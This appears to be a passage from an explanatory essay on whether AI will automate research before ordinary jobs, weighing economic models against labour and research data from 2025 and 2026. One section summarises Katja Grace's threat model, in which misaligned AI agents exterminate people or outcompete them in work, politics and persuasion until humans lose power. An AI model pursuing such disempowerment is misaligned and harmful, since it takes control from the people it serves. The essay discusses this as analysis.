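Erdil and Barnett anticipated this reply. AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If ideas and experiments complement each other, adding artificial researchers to a fixed stock of chips soon stops helping. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. One estimate for labour and machinery in American manufacturing is 0.7, and Erdil and Barnett argue that a value this low would end the acceleration before algorithms became even ten times more efficient.

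Davidson answered them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculated that if the figure for manufacturing held for AI research, an unlimited supply of artificial researchers could speed up algorithmic progress only about sixfold. He thought a limit below tenfold was implausible. Economists' estimates typically come from settings in which the ratio of workers to machines varied by a factor of about two, so applying them to millions of artificial researchers means extrapolating far beyond the data. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. And as algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments.

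Even so, Davidson gave only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could multiply effective compute by 100,000 in under a year. That would be a larger increase than his best guess for the whole gap between 20 per cent and full automation. So it remains uncertain whether AI will master research or ordinary jobs first.

Erdil and Barnett also disagree with Karnofsky less than it seems. They predict "highly disruptive waves of automation" before any explosion in technology, and think AI will displace workers on a large scale. But they also expect people to remain better than AI at some complementary tasks for a long time. Displaced workers could move into those tasks, and then there would be no technological unemployment in Karnofsky's sense.

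### What GATE implies for wages

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy, shows how much those remaining tasks could matter. In the model, investment in AI leads to automation, which raises output, and part of that output pays for more AI. Every task needs some labour, human or artificial, and a shortage in one task holds back the rest.

GATE covers two extremes. In one, people whose tasks AI takes over move smoothly to the remaining tasks. In the other, they leave the labour force for good. The model can't show which is more realistic, because it assumes one or the other. It also leaves out the choice between work and leisure that creates a reservation wage.

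The paper solves for the best plan for society and doesn't model a labour market. But we can use its production formula to calculate how much an extra hour of human work would add to output, which is roughly what competing employers would pay for it. The figures below come from that calculation, not from Epoch AI's simulations. They assume that people move freely between tasks, buildings and machinery stay fixed, labour's share of income is 60 per cent, and tasks complement each other quite strongly (the model's substitution parameter is −1). Output and wages both start at 1.

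| Tasks AI can do | Amount of AI labour | Output | Human wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 1 |
| Half | Equal to the human workforce | 1.5 | 0.76 |
| Half | Unlimited | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 90% | Unlimited | 16 | 16 |
| All | 99 times the human workforce | 16 | 0.16 |

The last two rows have the same output, but wages are a hundred times lower in the last one. While some tasks still require people, output depends on those people and their pay rises. Once AI can do every task, a person's work is worth only as much as that of one more copy of the AI. Wages can also dip early on, as in the second row, when displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks before AI has become abundant.

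This supports Karnofsky's belief that the last jobs could pay well, provided that workers can do them. If they can't, GATE's other extreme applies, and people could be permanently out of work while AI still falls well short of automating everything. However, the model can't settle which order is right, because it has a single line of tasks that AI works through as it becomes more capable, with no distinction between manual and mental work. It also holds general technological progress constant, so AI never speeds up research outside AI development, which leaves out much of what makes PASTA important.

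### Joblessness and loss of power

Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, argues that mass unemployment and catastrophe from AI are often the same event, whereas everyone so far treats them as two events that could come in either order. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, considers AI agents that can do everything better than humans, act independently and have the wrong goals. Such agents might deliberately exterminate people. Even without an attack, they could outcompete people in work, investing, politics and persuasion until people had no way to get what they needed. Unemployment would then be the most visible part of a general loss of power. She finds it implausible that people could be unemployable and still do well in politics.

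She thinks that if people lost only their wages, the result would be a terrible upheaval but probably not extinction. She also accepts that AI that cared about people could leave them without jobs but safe.

The reply is that the danger comes from conflict and has little to do with joblessness. People who own land, shares or natural resources can live without wages as long as others respect their property. Under comparative advantage, they could even keep trading with far more capable machines. They are in danger if it is easier for the machines to take things than to buy them, which could happen while everyone still has a job. But this reply relies on courts, police and governments continuing to protect people's property, and these are among the institutions that Grace expects more capable agents to end up controlling.

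Her argument also begins with AI that is better than people at everything. The job-displacing AI Karnofsky described might match only the least employable tenth of the population. At that stage, millions of people could be out of work while others still ran companies, laboratories and the government.

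## How the predicted order compares with research and jobs in 2025 and 2026

Karnofsky joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2025. That July he recorded a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, which came out in October. He has a large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife co-founded the company and is its president. AI companies benefit when people expect their products to become very powerful, but he had held much the same view of research since 2021.

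Karnofsky called research and development "the human superpower". He thinks people run the planet because they invent things, not because they are strong or fast. He argued that a million more scientists would greatly speed up a field, but that adding a million experts in persuasion would probably change few votes. If AI still did research worse than a good human team, even with all the help it could get, it would be unlikely to take over the world or decide a conflict between countries.

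Karnofsky most wanted people to watch AI's ability to do AI research. He thought it would probably be the earliest sign that AI could do research in general. Even if AI could do nothing else, it might then improve so quickly that it soon gained other abilities. This ability is also easier to measure. Testing whether AI can do robotics research would mean organising AI systems into teams, giving them plenty of resources and tracking the results. He knew of nobody doing that for robotics, but AI companies do it every day in their own work.

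This threshold is narrower than PASTA. It fits his earlier suggestion that transformative AI might arrive before mass unemployment, because AI research requires hardly any manual work.

Karnofsky considered a case where AI systems are each as good as a human AI researcher, but cheaper and far more numerous. He gave even odds that the six to twelve months after that point would bring as much progress as the previous several years. A little later he gave the same odds for "some kind of godlike superhuman intelligence within a year", a much bigger claim, so his 50 per cent is best read as a rough guess.

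The main objection, which Erdil and Barnett also raise, is that a million extra researchers would still have to share the same chips. Karnofsky answered that companies want more top researchers even when they get no extra chips, and pointed to Meta's very large pay offers. He added that a company with plenty of talent and few chips would reorganise its work around ideas that need less computing. He granted that chips might become the limit after some amount of improvement.

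Those pay offers show that one more excellent researcher is valuable, but they are weak evidence of how valuable the millionth would be. Davidson had made a similar objection to economists' estimates, which extrapolate from small changes in the number of workers to enormous ones. Karnofsky's answer extrapolates in the same way, but to an optimistic conclusion.

His interviewer also pointed out that the number of human researchers has grown enormously over 50 years without technology advancing faster. Karnofsky agreed that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, but he expected AI to add enough researchers to outweigh this difficulty.

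*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces how the job forecasts of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, changed. In May 2025, two months before the interview, Amodei said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. In January 2026 he described AI as a general substitute for human labour that would displace less skilled workers before more skilled ones, which is close to the order Karnofsky had doubted. By May 2026 he was suggesting that if AI did 90 per cent of a job, people would expand the other 10 per cent. In June he said lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" after all.

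Amodei's original forecast has until May 2030 to come true. Even if it does, a spike in unemployment would count as technological unemployment only if it lasted.

### AI in research by December 2026

In mathematics, AI has moved far ahead of the old expectations. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a computer-checked version and described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

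The same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. An unreleased Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two computer scientists simplified and strengthened it. One running time falls from roughly *n*² steps to *n*^1.9992, where *n* is the size of the problem. The saving is tiny, but researchers had assumed no such saving was possible.

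On 2 December, Anthropic posted a counterexample, found by one of its models, that settles the decades-old invariant subspace problem. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras discusses it in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). The AI researchers who answered the 2016 survey had expected AI to be able to produce publishable mathematics almost three decades after it could work in retail sales.

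However, mathematics suits AI unusually well because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check proofs. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that AI will do as well in medical research, which requires laboratory work such as preparing tissue samples.

Economics is a more ordinary kind of desk work. Jason Furman was a junior economist at the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Clinton and later chaired it under President Obama. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) writes that AI directed by senior colleagues could easily do 95 per cent of that junior job. The other 5 per cent was looking after the economist Joseph Stiglitz on trips, including finding him a new tie after he spilled something on his.

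Furman thinks AI and about ten people could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did. He doesn't think AI could do the chair's job, which is largely briefing the president, testifying to Congress and sitting in meetings. He says this is because the work is different, not because the chair is cleverer or more senior. His estimate is a personal judgement, and many of his former colleagues reacted badly to it. Still, it supports Karnofsky's doubts about ranking jobs by the schooling they require, and the work Furman leaves to people is mostly social.

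AI has reached some highly skilled work early, but that falls well short of PASTA, which has to do essentially all the human work in research. In October 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published figures on its own progress, which the news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but the laboratory found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

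If every change used to take equally long, and people still spent as much time as before on that 88 per cent, automating the other 12 per cent would make coding at most 14 per cent faster. The real gain could be much larger, because a person may need only minutes to steer a change that used to take a day to write. But coding is only part of AI research, and faster coding doesn't make experiments finish sooner.

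In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). His statement and the October report could both be true, although they seem to conflict. If discoveries are getting harder, as Karnofsky believes, AI might be contributing a great deal while overall progress only keeps its old pace. Even so, a laboratory that needs people for most of its code changes has not automated AI research, and PASTA would have to automate much more than AI research.

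### Jobs in late 2026

There has been no mass unemployment either. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier and below the 5 to 6 per cent Karnofsky cited in 2021.

That rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, as many did in the towns hit by Chinese imports. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job is a better check. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) puts it at 80.7 per cent. In July a similar figure was close to its highest level in decades.

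The labour force appears to have shrunk by about a million people over the past year. Berger, a labour-market economist, attributes this to a change in the population estimates in January 2026, which the bureau did not apply to earlier months. In an experimental series that corrects for the change, the labour force grew by 337,000.

Karnofsky's 2021 argument was about the least employable tenth of the population, and their prospects don't seem to have worsened. Unemployment among adults without a high school diploma was 5.0 per cent in November, down from 6.8 per cent a year earlier. This rate fluctuates from month to month (it was 4.3 per cent in September), but unemployment also fell among people with only a high school diploma.

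Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market when he reviewed 18 months of the company's research in July 2026. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory found unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers whose jobs contain few. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

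McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are uneven. Every occupation in the O\*NET database includes tasks that Claude does not handle, and people still have to direct it and catch its mistakes. Karnofsky expects displaced workers to find something else to do for a similar reason, but in McCrory's account the remaining tasks are inside the same job.

The figures look most worrying for white-collar work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and a group called RAISE US. The study estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if employment had kept to its 2005–19 path, mostly because employers hired fewer people rather than because they laid people off. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy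 has added 4.4 million jobs.

The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the starting point. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, estimates a shortfall of about 3 million jobs in a group of white-collar industries by projecting forward their growth from 2015 to 2019, a period without a recession. The November study also lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes, so neither number measures how many jobs AI has taken.

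*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. More experienced workers show no comparable gap.

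Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap persists when they leave out technology firms and allow for rising interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before many people used generative AI.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates these figures every month in its *Canaries dashboard*, and the October 2026 edition is harder to interpret. Over the past year, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 5.4 per cent for young women and 3.1 per cent for young men. In the least exposed fifth, it fell by 3.6 per cent for young women but grew by 1.1 per cent for young men. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations was therefore about four percentage points for young men but only about two for young women.

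The US Census Bureau's working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) finds that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI had employment 5 percentage points lower at first and earnings 13 per cent lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no spike in unemployment among recent graduates as a whole in summer 2026, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

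These findings are compatible, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but takes a worse-paid job elsewhere has lost out without being unemployed. Karnofsky expected displaced workers to move into other jobs, although he was hopeful about what those jobs would pay.

So far, AI has not affected jobs in order from low-skilled to high-skilled. Employment of young software developers has fallen since 2022, while employment of young home health aides has grown. Within the professions, though, beginners have fared worse than their seniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found employment losses among young workers in jobs that rely on knowledge people can write down and teach, and gains among experienced workers in jobs that rely on knowledge people pick up through practice.

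Even software development isn't clearly shrinking. Berger (2026) notes in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* that developers' share of US employment rose over the past year, although AI has changed their work more than most people's.

### Trucks and care work

Karnofsky's example in 2021 was the truck driver. Driverless trucking has since become a real but young business. Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, announced in May 2025 that it had begun hauling freight without drivers between Dallas and Houston.

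Employment in transport and warehousing changed little in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That total combines truckers with couriers and warehouse staff, so modest losses among drivers might not show in it, but the displacement of more than 3 million drivers almost certainly would. In all, 6.9 million Americans were unemployed, about 900,000 fewer than a year before. Karnofsky's prediction that the drivers would find other work is still untested, because most of them haven't had to look for it.

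Care work has held up as Karnofsky expected. Health care added an average of 30,000 jobs a month over the year to October, nearly half of all the jobs the economy gained. Among home health aides, the youngest workers are now seeing the largest gains in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's data. This is only indirect evidence about robots. Employers might keep hiring aides because robots can't wash and dress a patient, because robots that could do it cost too much, or because patients want a person. Only the first reason would support his view that manual skill is holding AI back.

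### Growth, productivity and slow adoption

An explosion in technology caused by AI should eventually show up in economic output. In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky wondered what it would be like for the economy to grow by 100 per cent a year. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate, which is fast for a rich country but well within ordinary experience. Some of that growth came from spending on AI infrastructure, which counts whether or not the AI turns out to be useful.

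The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour of work in American businesses was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. The average from 1988 to 2022 was about 1.9 per cent, so productivity across the whole economy is not growing explosively. But Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that the main white-collar industries had kept increasing their output over three years even though their employment had fallen by 1.9 per cent from its peak in November 2022. Erdil and Barnett, unlike Karnofsky, expected broad automation of jobs before the automation of research. The figures don't show who is right, because neither has happened yet.

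One explanation for the calm is that new technology takes a long time to spread. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, made this case to AI researchers in July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he argues that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He compares AI to electricity. After scientists worked out the principles, other people still had to turn them into products, and businesses had to adopt those products.

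Narayanan thinks AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. He says his account holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the historical pattern. Karnofsky is worried about that exception, so they disagree mainly about how likely it is and how much it would change outside the laboratory. They are closer on jobs, since neither expects a breakthrough in research to cause immediate mass unemployment.

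Slow adoption makes Karnofsky's claim harder to test, because he compared the dates at which AI becomes *able* to do things. If employers take ten years to use what AI can already do, low unemployment in 2026 doesn't prove that AI can't do ordinary jobs. McCrory's findings suggest that limited ability is still part of the explanation, because Claude doesn't yet cover all the tasks of any occupation.

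Slow adoption may also hold back AI research less than ordinary work, as Davidson expected, which would favour Karnofsky's order. But it would hold back the wider transformation too, because putting the new discoveries to use would require building factories and power stations.

To find out when AI could replace low-skilled workers, researchers would have to test it on whole jobs. Karnofsky's point about robotics research also applies here. For example, researchers would have to give machines every possible help with everything a care assistant does in a week, and measure how well the machines performed.
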